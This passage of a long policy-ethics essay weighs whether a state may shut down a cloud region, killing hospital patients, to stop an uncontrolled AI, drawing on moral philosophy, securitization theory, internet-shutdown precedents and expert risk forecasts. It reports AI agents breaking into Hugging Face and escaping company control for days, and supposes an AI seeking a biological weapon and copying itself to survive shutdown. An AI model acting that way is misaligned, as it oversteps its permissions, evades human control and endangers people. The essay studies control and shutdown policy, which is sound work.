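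According to Jeff McMahan, someone who withdraws a protection merely allows the resulting harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs her continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. The cloud company provides its service and has to keep it running, so it would be allowing the deaths if it switched off the region, whereas State A would be killing if it disabled the same machines, because it doesn't provide the service. McMahan accepts that people can act as a team, which gives State A a moral reason, as well as a legal one, to seek the company's cooperation.

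Other philosophers classify these cases differently. Quinn would count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless would count even a passerby who moves the net to save five people as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call such cases "enabling" harm, which is harder to justify than allowing harm but easier to justify than doing it. Their category fits the shutdown fairly well, because State A takes away something that the hospitals have paid for and that belongs to neither State A nor the AI, but does not attack the patients.

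Many people who would condemn Foot's judge still think that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Judith Jarvis Thomson devised this version but rejected that verdict 22 years later. She argued that someone who would not turn the trolley onto herself is not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. By the same argument, State A may not order the shutdown unless it would do so if the 60 hospitals were its own. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons to limit the damage remain. This reply helps State A less than it helps the bystander, because State A's ministers would be choosing whose patients to put at risk, not whether to sacrifice themselves.

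State A's duties also change if a company there built the AI and the government shares the blame. Jason Hanna gives the example of a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the person about to drink from it. She must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an unconscious man to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By analogy, a state that helped to release an AI has a stronger duty to stop it, but no greater freedom to kill patients in another country in doing so.

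### Intended and foreseen deaths

Two bombers may expect to kill the same number of civilians, one as a side effect of destroying a munitions factory and the other in order to terrify the population. Under the doctrine of double effect, the first attack can be permissible but the second cannot, because only the second uses the deaths as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing in self-defense.

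The shutdown would stop the AI just as well if every hospital switched to paper records in time and no patients died, so the deaths are foreseen but unintended. That would change if State A cut off the hospitals to frighten State B's government into cooperating, because the patients' suffering would then be part of the plan.

A defender of the German law could say much the same about the passengers, since shooting down the plane would protect people on the ground even if everyone aboard survived. Critics of double effect call this the problem of closeness. Destroying an airliner in flight is so close to killing the people inside it that the distinction between intending their deaths and only foreseeing them looks like a trick. Disrupting a hospital is less close to killing its patients, because doctors and backup systems may still save them.

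Judgments about intention can also be biased. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already thinks the shutdown is wrong may therefore see the deaths as deliberate.

Even an unintended harm must be proportionate to the good, and whoever causes it must try to reduce it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause such harm must accept extra risk to themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to spare others. State A might therefore have to warn the hospitals first, even if the AI could use the delay. Walzer's requirement also favors suspending the AI's accounts, which gives up a quarter of the reduction in risk but spares 95 people.

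### Judging a risk before or after the event

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an action must be justifiable to each person. It is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for reasons of his own. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that this means comparing the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, without adding complaints together. Saving one woman's life comes before sparing any number of people a headache. Likewise, a day without card payments for millions of people would not outweigh one patient's death, unless some of those people were in serious danger themselves.

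This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Johann Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of their legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Scanlon originally judged such choices by their outcome, or "ex post". On that view, doctors should choose the first vaccine, because the second will almost certainly fail to save some child, whose complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralyzed leg.

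Frick judges the choice of vaccine by each child's prospects beforehand, or "ex ante". A parent who cared only about one child would plausibly choose the second vaccine, and the same is true for every child. Doctors could later tell every family, including those whose child died, that this choice was best for their child at the time. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) departed from his earlier work and accepted that people should sometimes judge risks this way.

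Nobody can identify in advance the 100 patients who would die in the shutdown, so State A might offer them Frick's justification. Whether it could do so honestly depends on each person's odds. Suppose the region's hospitals serve ten million people, 20,000 of them are inpatients on the day of the shutdown, and only inpatients die because of it. The table gives each person's odds if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 and the shutdown cuts it by a fifth. In the case where the AI would kill one million people, the victims could be anyone alive.

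| Person | Risk of death from the shutdown | Risk removed if the AI would kill everyone | Risk removed if the AI would kill one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the hospitals serve, before knowing who will be ill | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 million |
| An inpatient on the day | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 million |
| Someone in another country | None | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 million |

If the AI would kill everyone, the shutdown is in the interest of the people in the first row, and State A could justify it to each of them. It is against the interest of the inpatients, because it raises their risk by more than it lowers anyone else's. Frick's method would therefore support a shutdown policy if State B's people had agreed on it a year earlier, when few knew whether they would be in the hospital, but it could oppose the same shutdown on the day.

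If the AI would kill one million people, the shutdown would save 2,000 lives in expectation and lose 100. It would still leave everyone the hospitals serve worse off on balance, because the benefit is spread over eight billion people while the danger falls on those who rely on the hospitals. Someone who maximizes expected value would order this shutdown, but a contractualist who follows Frick would refuse.

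Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In one of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the one behind ordinary glass or disfigures the 25 behind heavy glass. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, then according to contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies, and on Frick's view you should let the villain kill that hostage. Rüger finds no reason why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

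On the same reasoning, State A could make a shutdown easier to justify by never asking which patients depend on the cloud. Frick excuses ignorance when the information would be very expensive to get, but that exception would probably not apply if a few telephone calls to hospitals were enough. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for officials' ignorance. A patient who was already certain to die in an outage because of her condition would then keep her full complaint, even though nobody could name her.

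Frick's view also has trouble explaining what State A would owe afterward. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view cannot show why victims of a permitted risk should receive compensation, and the dead patients' families would find that hard to accept.

Judging by outcomes also makes it hard to account for how likely the deaths are. If the shutdown goes ahead, some patients will almost certainly die. If it does not, perhaps nobody will die, or perhaps billions will, each with a complaint as strong as a patient's. A contractualist who ignored the likelihood of those deaths would have to treat even the smallest chance of catastrophe like a certain death, and one who discounted unlikely deaths would be moving toward Frick's view. The philosopher Tomi Francis rejects the usual versions of both views. He argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk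 of serious harm to a great many rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. His position could justify a shutdown without requiring one whenever it would reduce total expected harm.

Bognar, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism for such trade-offs in public health emergencies, where governments have traditionally relied on cost-benefit analysis. The table partly supports his doubts, since the answer depends on when State A asks the question.

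### Limits that give way

Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist facing an AI that might kill everyone would have to mean this literally. Most people find that hard to accept, and the usual alternative is threshold deontology. On this view, a limit holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but it no longer applies once enough is at stake. The threshold may be fixed, or it may rise with the seriousness of the wrong.

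Suppose State A is permitted to cause an innocent person's death only if doing so saves at least 1,000 others. If the AI would kill everyone and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the shutdown saves 160,000 expected lives for each patient who dies, far above the threshold. If the chance is one in a million, it saves 16, and State A must leave the region running. If the AI would kill only one million people, the shutdown saves just 20 expected lives for each patient who dies, even on the more alarmed adviser's estimate.

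This calculation applies the threshold to expected lives, and a deontologist may object that it concedes too much. The threshold only multiplies the break-even probability by 1,000, from 1 in 16 million to 1 in 16,000 when everyone's life is at stake. The limit then just gives harm to patients more weight in the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same worry, that threshold deontology could collapse into a kind of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

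The alternatives are worse for a threat that is vast but improbable. If only the size of the catastrophe counts, eight billion deaths exceed any sensible threshold however unlikely they are, and the limit gives no protection against fanaticism. If the catastrophe must be nearly certain, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction would not lift the limit. State A could require both a minimum size and a minimum probability, but it would then have to justify both numbers.

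Larry Alexander objects that any such number is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. A threshold also leads to strange results. If 999 people are in danger, a rescuer might be allowed to put one more in danger to reach the threshold, and then kill an innocent person to save them all. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the charge as one of desperation, since thresholds seem unconnected to the theory they are meant to save.

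One reply is that a distinction can be real even if its edge is blurred. Some men are bald, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man no longer bald. This reply works for cases far from the edge, where any reasonable threshold gives the same answer. But in State A's case, with everyone's life at stake, the two advisers' estimates imply anything from 16 to 160,000 lives for each patient, and most thresholds people would propose lie between those figures.

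State A may also be unsure whether it would break a limit, because some outages harm no patients. A common answer is to permit an action if the chance of wrongly harming someone is low enough. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, finds this cutoff as arbitrary as the other kind.

### Supreme emergency

The best-known threshold comes from the ethics of war. Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) includes a chapter on "supreme emergency", which uses Britain's decision to bomb German cities as its example. As Lund's *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (2011) summarizes the doctrine, a nation fighting a just war may be permitted to attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Critics object that this contradicts Walzer's own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund replies that the exemption is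 tightly limited and reflects the value Walzer places on political communities.

The German judges left open a similar question, whether people might have to give up their lives to protect the community from attacks aimed at destroying it, because the aviation law dealt with lesser dangers.

An uncontrolled AI, unlike an invading army, has no enemy state behind it. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine seems to cover threats with no enemy behind them, but he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Even if it is, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is hardly an imminent disaster, and the shutdown is hardly necessary while State A can still have the accounts suspended. State A would have a much better case under the doctrine if investigators had found the biological weapon and the account suspension had failed.

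*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the possibility that a country's enemies could use the same exemption. If State A may disable State B's hospitals whenever its own advisers are alarmed enough, State B may do the same to State A.

State A may not need so strong an excuse. Walzer's exemption permits attacks aimed at civilians, whereas the patients' deaths would be a side effect of the shutdown. State A could defend the shutdown by showing that it was proportionate and that the state had done what it could to spare the patients. It would still have to estimate the deaths honestly. In a 2006 preface, Walzer criticized the case for invading Iraq because it depended on an optimistic view of the war's costs, and he thought leaders had no moral right to such optimism about risks they impose on other people. By that standard, if State A's estimate of 100 deaths could be five times too low,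 it should ask whether it would still order the shutdown at 500.

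## The fear that catastrophe will excuse any damage

Officials who want a shutdown might underestimate the harm it would do, as Walzer feared with war, but they might also exaggerate the catastrophe they hope to prevent. The exaggeration is harder to catch, because hospitals can count deaths after an outage, but nobody can check the chance of a catastrophe against past cases.

People who distrust claims of catastrophe fear that such claims will stop the proportionality test from restraining anyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the AI will kill everyone alive. A shutdown that cuts that risk by a fifth saves 16 million lives in expectation, so officials could call it proportionate if it killed fewer people than that. If they also count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the expected saving is 20 trillion lives. Only eight billion people are alive, so any shutdown would kill fewer people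 than that and pass the test.

A lower probability justifies fewer deaths. At one in a million, the more skeptical adviser's estimate, a proportionate shutdown could kill at most 1,600 people. But the officials who choose between the advisers may also want the shutdown. If they choose the more alarmed adviser, they can justify ten thousand times as many deaths, and nobody can prove them wrong.

Unlike the worry about fanaticism, this one arises even when the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny, because the people who supply the numbers have their own reasons to want a particular answer.

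### How an issue becomes an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the political side of this process, which they called securitization. In ordinary politics, people argue about an issue and officials follow the usual procedures. Leaders securitize the issue when they persuade others that it threatens something's survival, which takes it "beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025).

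The process starts when a speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something people value, such as a state, a species or a way of life, will be destroyed unless someone acts at once. The theory's term for the threatened thing is the "referent object". According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, the speaker has to convey that a point of no return is near, often by exaggerating the threat, and then offer a way out. The speaker argues that if we fail to solve this problem, nothing else will matter.

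So far the speaker has only made what the theory calls a securitizing move. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, still has to accept the claim. If it does, leaders can take emergency measures that the audience would normally refuse.

In a single evening, a minister in State A could announce that the AI in State B will end humanity unless someone disables the region that night, and persuade her parliament to agree. That might not be hard. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The patients who would die live in State B, so she does not need their consent.

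Securitization theory cannot be used to judge whether the minister is right. It treats security as a quality "not of threats but of their handling", a phrase quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*. A true warning could go through the same steps as a false one. Buzan and his coauthors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, but they did not think every threat was imaginary.

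Critics have questioned whether all the steps are necessary. The security scholar Floyd argues that securitization requires neither an audience's approval nor an existential threat. In her view, a speaker securitizes an issue by declaring a threat, then acting and citing that threat as the justification. State A's government could therefore securitize the AI without asking its parliament or mentioning extinction. Her account makes the problem wider than the original theory suggests, and some of the precedents support it.

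### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

In November 2001, intelligence officers briefed US Vice President Dick Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

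Anyone who reasons by expected value should reject Cheney's rule. If the AI has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one million people, an official following the rule would credit the shutdown with saving 200,000 lives instead of 2,000. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. There may well be a 1 percent chance that disabling State B's computers starts a war, and the official would have to treat that war as certain too.

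According to Suskind, the doctrine guided much of what the American government did next, including the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In public, however, its leaders claimed far more than a 1 percent chance. Cheney said in August 2002 there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, and the war killed well over 100,000 civilians. Britain's official inquiry, led by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

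Iraq is therefore a poor test of what happens when leaders take a small probability seriously. It is much better evidence that leaders who want to act will overstate uncertain intelligence, especially when secrecy keeps others from checking it. State A's evidence about the AI might well be secret too, and most of the people harmed would again be foreigners.

The two cases differ in how long the decision could safely wait. UN inspectors were working in Iraq before the war, and on March 7, 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence or "plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. A few more months of inspections would probably have exposed the mistake at little risk, but even a few hours' delay could give an uncontrolled AI time to copy itself. A mistaken 72-hour outage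 is also far easier to end than a mistaken war.

### Governments that cut off the internet

Governments already switch off networks that hospitals and banks use, and they do it often. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the latest annual count from the digital rights group Access Now, documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. There were 304 the year before and 289 the year before that. (The count includes blocks on single apps as well as full blackouts, and Access Now campaigns against all of them.)

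Of these, 64 took place during protests and political instability. Excluding India, where the law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, the authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 percent of them. When they gave a reason, they cited national security or public safety, yet most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. In Tanzania, the authorities imposed a five-day national blackout while security forces were shooting protesters.

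Internet shutdowns can harm people who need urgent help. When the authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shut down the internet in January 2025 during a rebel offensive on Goma, a UN humanitarian official reported that the loss of access severely hindered the aid response. Shutdowns can also cause harm across borders. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 18 of the year's shutdowns to perpetrators outside the affected territory, and one of Cameroon's shutdowns disrupted connections in the Central African Republic.

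Some governments have shut down the internet without claiming a threat to anyone's survival. Six countries imposed 11 shutdowns to stop students cheating in exams, and Sudan cut mobile internet nationwide for this purpose during a civil war. Floyd's version of securitization fits these cases better than the original does. The cases also suggest that banning talk of extinction would not prevent much abuse, because officials can use lesser problems as excuses.

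Internet shutdowns are the closest precedent for State A's method. Their purpose is usually different, since a government that shuts down the internet during protests intends to cut people off, while patients' deaths would be a side effect of stopping an AI. But outsiders often can't tell what the purpose is. A government facing protests could announce that an uncontrolled AI was running in the capital's data centers and disable the network for a week. Journalists would have no easy way to find out whether the AI existed.

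### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

Lawyers have also struggled to hold a limit when survival is at stake. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the Court answered that it would generally be unlawful, but said it could not conclude definitively whether this held in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, settled it with his casting vote. Three of the seven dissenters thought that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances.

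Of the three precedents, this one is closest to the argument that people fear. The judges were firm about protecting civilians in ordinary war but became unsure when they imagined a state facing destruction, much as Walzer did with supreme emergency. A lawyer for State A could add that if a threat to one state's survival can cast doubt on such a rule, a threat to everyone's survival should do so more easily.

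The opinion gives her less support than that, however, because the judges left open whether using the weapons would be lawful. They also held that self-defense must be necessary and proportionate, whatever weapon a state uses. Bedjaoui wrote separately that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above humanity's. His remark supports stopping an AI that really threatens everyone, but it also counts against a shutdown that might provoke a nuclear war.

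In practice, the two cases are not very alike. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody knows how far a government would stretch the exception. A shutdown looks much less terrible than a nuclear strike, so it is more tempting to excuse.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to strike data centers

The best-known argument of this kind about AI is Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for *Time*, which called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training large AI systems. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online forum discussion of the article, quotes its most controversial passage. If a country that has not joined the ban builds a large cluster of AI chips, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

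He thinks that if people build superhuman AI now, everyone will die. In his view, learning to make it safe could take thirty years or more, and there would be no second attempt after a failure. He believes a cluster in one country therefore threatens people everywhere, including those who live next to it, so he does not regard destroying it as a contest between nations.

Yudkowsky would strike chips that someone might use to build a dangerous system, whereas State A would be trying to stop one already running on machines that hospitals also use. His proposal would destroy equipment, but it might do less immediate harm if the chips were used for nothing else. The larger danger is how the attacked country would respond.

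Several people in the discussion objected to using a possible catastrophe to excuse any damage. One warned against doing "crazy-sounding stuff" on the basis of a quick expected-value calculation. Another wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom above 99 percent, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20 percent.

The arithmetic doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Suppose the policy raises the chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people by ten percentage points. That adds 200 million expected deaths, which the policy would offset by lowering the chance of extinction by 2.5 points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent only has to believe that the policy removes an eighth of that risk. To reject the plan at 20 percent, a critic would have to argue that it would reduce the risk by less than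 that, that the war is more likely, or that some acts are wrong whatever the totals. The objection about "crazy-sounding stuff" is closer to the last argument, and people who distrust catastrophic claims would stress that objection.

One commenter made the more modest criticism that someone whose estimate is far from other experts' should be careful about acting on it. The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from other experts. State A's government would be acting, and it might have heard only from the advisers it chose.

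Defenders answered that any serious treaty needs enforcement, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before force. They pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But another commenter noted that both times a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and some historians think the 1981 raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret program. The two raids show that a strike need not lead to war, but not that a strike against China would be safe or that a strike would do much to reduce the danger.

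### The American orders and the kill switch bill

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic, for reasons of national security, to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

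The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to the think tank CEPA, the order hurt people who defend computer systems, and the government lifted it after several weeks.

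Nobody claimed that these models were uncontrolled or about to end the world, and Anthropic still had them on its own servers. But the order, like a regional shutdown, was too blunt to affect only its target. It also supports part of securitization theory. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* recounts that the White House had chosen a voluntary review of new models ten days before the order, then used export controls, "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The writer makes this criticism as a supporter of government oversight of AI.

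After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting two other senior officials. Stan considers it a drawback that the Trump administration would make that decision.

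Clément Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked. When the interviewer in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) asked whether he wanted the bill, he avoided a direct answer. He objected to concentrating powerful AI "behind closed doors", and noted that the attack had come from an unreleased OpenAI model. His staff had defended the company with an open model, one that anyone can download and run. He wanted more such models, and a legal duty to disclose attacks by AI agents. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* called him ambivalent about the bill, which seems fair.

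Delangue's company distributes open models, so he has a commercial interest in them. His answer is also incomplete, because better defenses at Hugging Face would not stop an AI already running in State B. His call for disclosure is more useful to State A. He wants companies to publish the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked an agent to do and the steps it took. Outsiders could use the traces to check whether an alarm was real.

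### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on stopping dangerous systems and more on withstanding them. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that slow adaptation by people and organizations will limit the pace of change more than the technology will. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Aligning AI with human aims is therefore only one of the defenses they want, and they call resilience the most neglected.

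Their argument applies well to regional shutdowns, though their essay isn't about them. Gruetzemacher's preparations for a shutdown are one form of resilience, and State B's hospitals could also keep usable records on site. These measures would also help the hospitals cope if the AI itself attacked the network, and they give officials no emergency powers to abuse.

Slow adaptation may not protect anyone from an uncontrolled AI. A new medical AI has to wait for regulators and cautious doctors, but a system that breaks into computers doesn't need their approval. Kapoor and colleagues might answer that acting in the physical world is slow and difficult even for a very capable system. Yudkowsky would reply that a superhuman system would find a way, and much of their disagreement is about this point. Resilience also takes years to build, so it is little help to a minister who receives an alarm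 tonight.

### Whether abuse discredits the warning

Those who take catastrophic risk seriously can reply that abusing an argument does not refute it. The failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq is not evidence about what an AI in State B can do, though it is relevant to how much to trust an official who warns of catastrophe.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 suspicious AI systems is dangerous, and that officials always raise the alarm when one is. If they also raise it for 1 in 100 of the harmless ones, a system that sets off an alarm has about a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. If they use AI as a pretext so often that they raise it for half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to about 1 in 500. An independent check can restore much of this lost reliability. Iraq supports this point, since the inspectors were right about the nuclear program, though the governments that invaded went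 ahead anyway.

Ignoring true warnings also kills people. In *Öneryıldız*, the Turkish case about the methane explosion, the authorities did not vent the gas after experts warned them, and 39 people died. The case is good support for acting on expert warnings, but much weaker support for a measure that would itself kill 100 people, because the hazard was familiar and the remedy was cheap.

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that the warning about AI is already coming true, because OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days during the Hugging Face attack in July. The campaign group ControlAI adds in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments have no infrastructure for shutting AI down quickly, although leaders of AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10 to 25 percent. The attack does show that agents can escape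 a company's control for days. That falls well short of a catastrophe, but no sensible government would now dismiss every alarm as a pretext.

False alarms also make true ones harder to believe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article worried that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would decide the doomsayers had overreacted. Anyone who thinks the danger is real therefore has a strong reason to want officials punished for inventing a threat.

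### Fixing limits in advance

A government can also decide before an emergency what it will refuse to do. The convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster is encouraging because states negotiated it while nobody was under pressure. The record on internet shutdowns is mixed. Rosson and Anthonio report that a West African court ruled Senegal's shutdown unlawful, but such a ruling comes after the harm. India has a rule about publishing shutdown orders, yet it had 65 shutdowns in 2025, more than any country except Myanmar. The 1996 opinion is more discouraging, because the judges could not agree on a firm limit even when they faced no emergency.

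Most of the legal safeguards govern who may order a shutdown and who may review the order. A simpler limit would directly address the fear that any harm can be made to look proportionate. State A could publish a maximum death toll, say 1,000, and refuse any shutdown it expected to kill more people than that. Officials could not raise the maximum by claiming that more lives were at stake.

The drawback is that the limit would also apply when the claim was true. If there were a 1 in 10 chance that the AI would kill everyone, a shutdown that killed 2,000 people would save 160 million lives in expectation, and few governments would obey the limit. If the limit were published, the breach would at least be obvious, and they would have to explain it to State B and their own voters.

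## How likely catastrophe is and how much a shutdown would reduce it

The worked example uses three invented numbers. One adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, another puts it at one in a million, and the shutdown removes a fifth of the risk. Surveys, forecasting panels, security tests and one large break-in offer some evidence about the real numbers, but most of it concerns a different question from the one State A faces.

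### From AI in general to one incident

Nearly all published estimates give the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at some point, or by some distant year. A shutdown decision depends on the chance that the particular incident will cause a catastrophe, which is usually much smaller.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 5 percent, and half of it comes from uncontrolled systems that somebody notices in time to consider a shutdown. The other half might come from people misusing AI, or from systems that nobody notices. If governments face 10 shutdown decisions before 2050, the average chance of catastrophe per decision is 1 in 400. If they face 1,000, it is 1 in 40,000.

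The average risk per incident is only a starting point, because an AI that has tried to obtain a biological weapon is far more dangerous than one that has rented some extra computers, and later incidents will probably involve more capable systems. But officials who put the total risk of catastrophe at 5 percent can't consistently treat each of 1,000 incidents as a 1 percent risk. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain.

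### What experts and forecasters expect

The newest forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panelists' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

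| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave it 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An event that kills 50 people does less harm than the shutdown in the example, which kills 100. The AI disasters that forecasters consider likely are therefore mostly too small to justify a regional shutdown, and larger ones are much less likely.

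The often-quoted figure of 5 percent comes from an older and larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The question set no deadline and included outcomes in which people lose power but survive, so the answers can't be used directly in a formula that counts deaths.

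The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that this framing promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about similar outcomes in four different wordings, and that three produced a median of 5 percent and the fourth 10 percent. That is a good answer to the worry about wording,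 but it does less to show that the respondents resemble the many researchers who did not take part.

Estimates can depend heavily on who takes part. When organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent, but these were people who had chosen to attend.

Forecasting tournaments have found similar gaps between groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to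 work through the question together, but its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* still gives 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates of State A's two advisers differ by a factor of ten thousand, which is no larger than the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's.

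Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. But nearly a fifth of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If a minister consults five models instead of experts and the models agree, it may be because they learned from the same polls.

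### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later argued for resilience, consider three ways to justify a probability in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can count past cases, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but no comparable theory predicts what people will build and how they will use it. The third way is personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for a government to defer to it.

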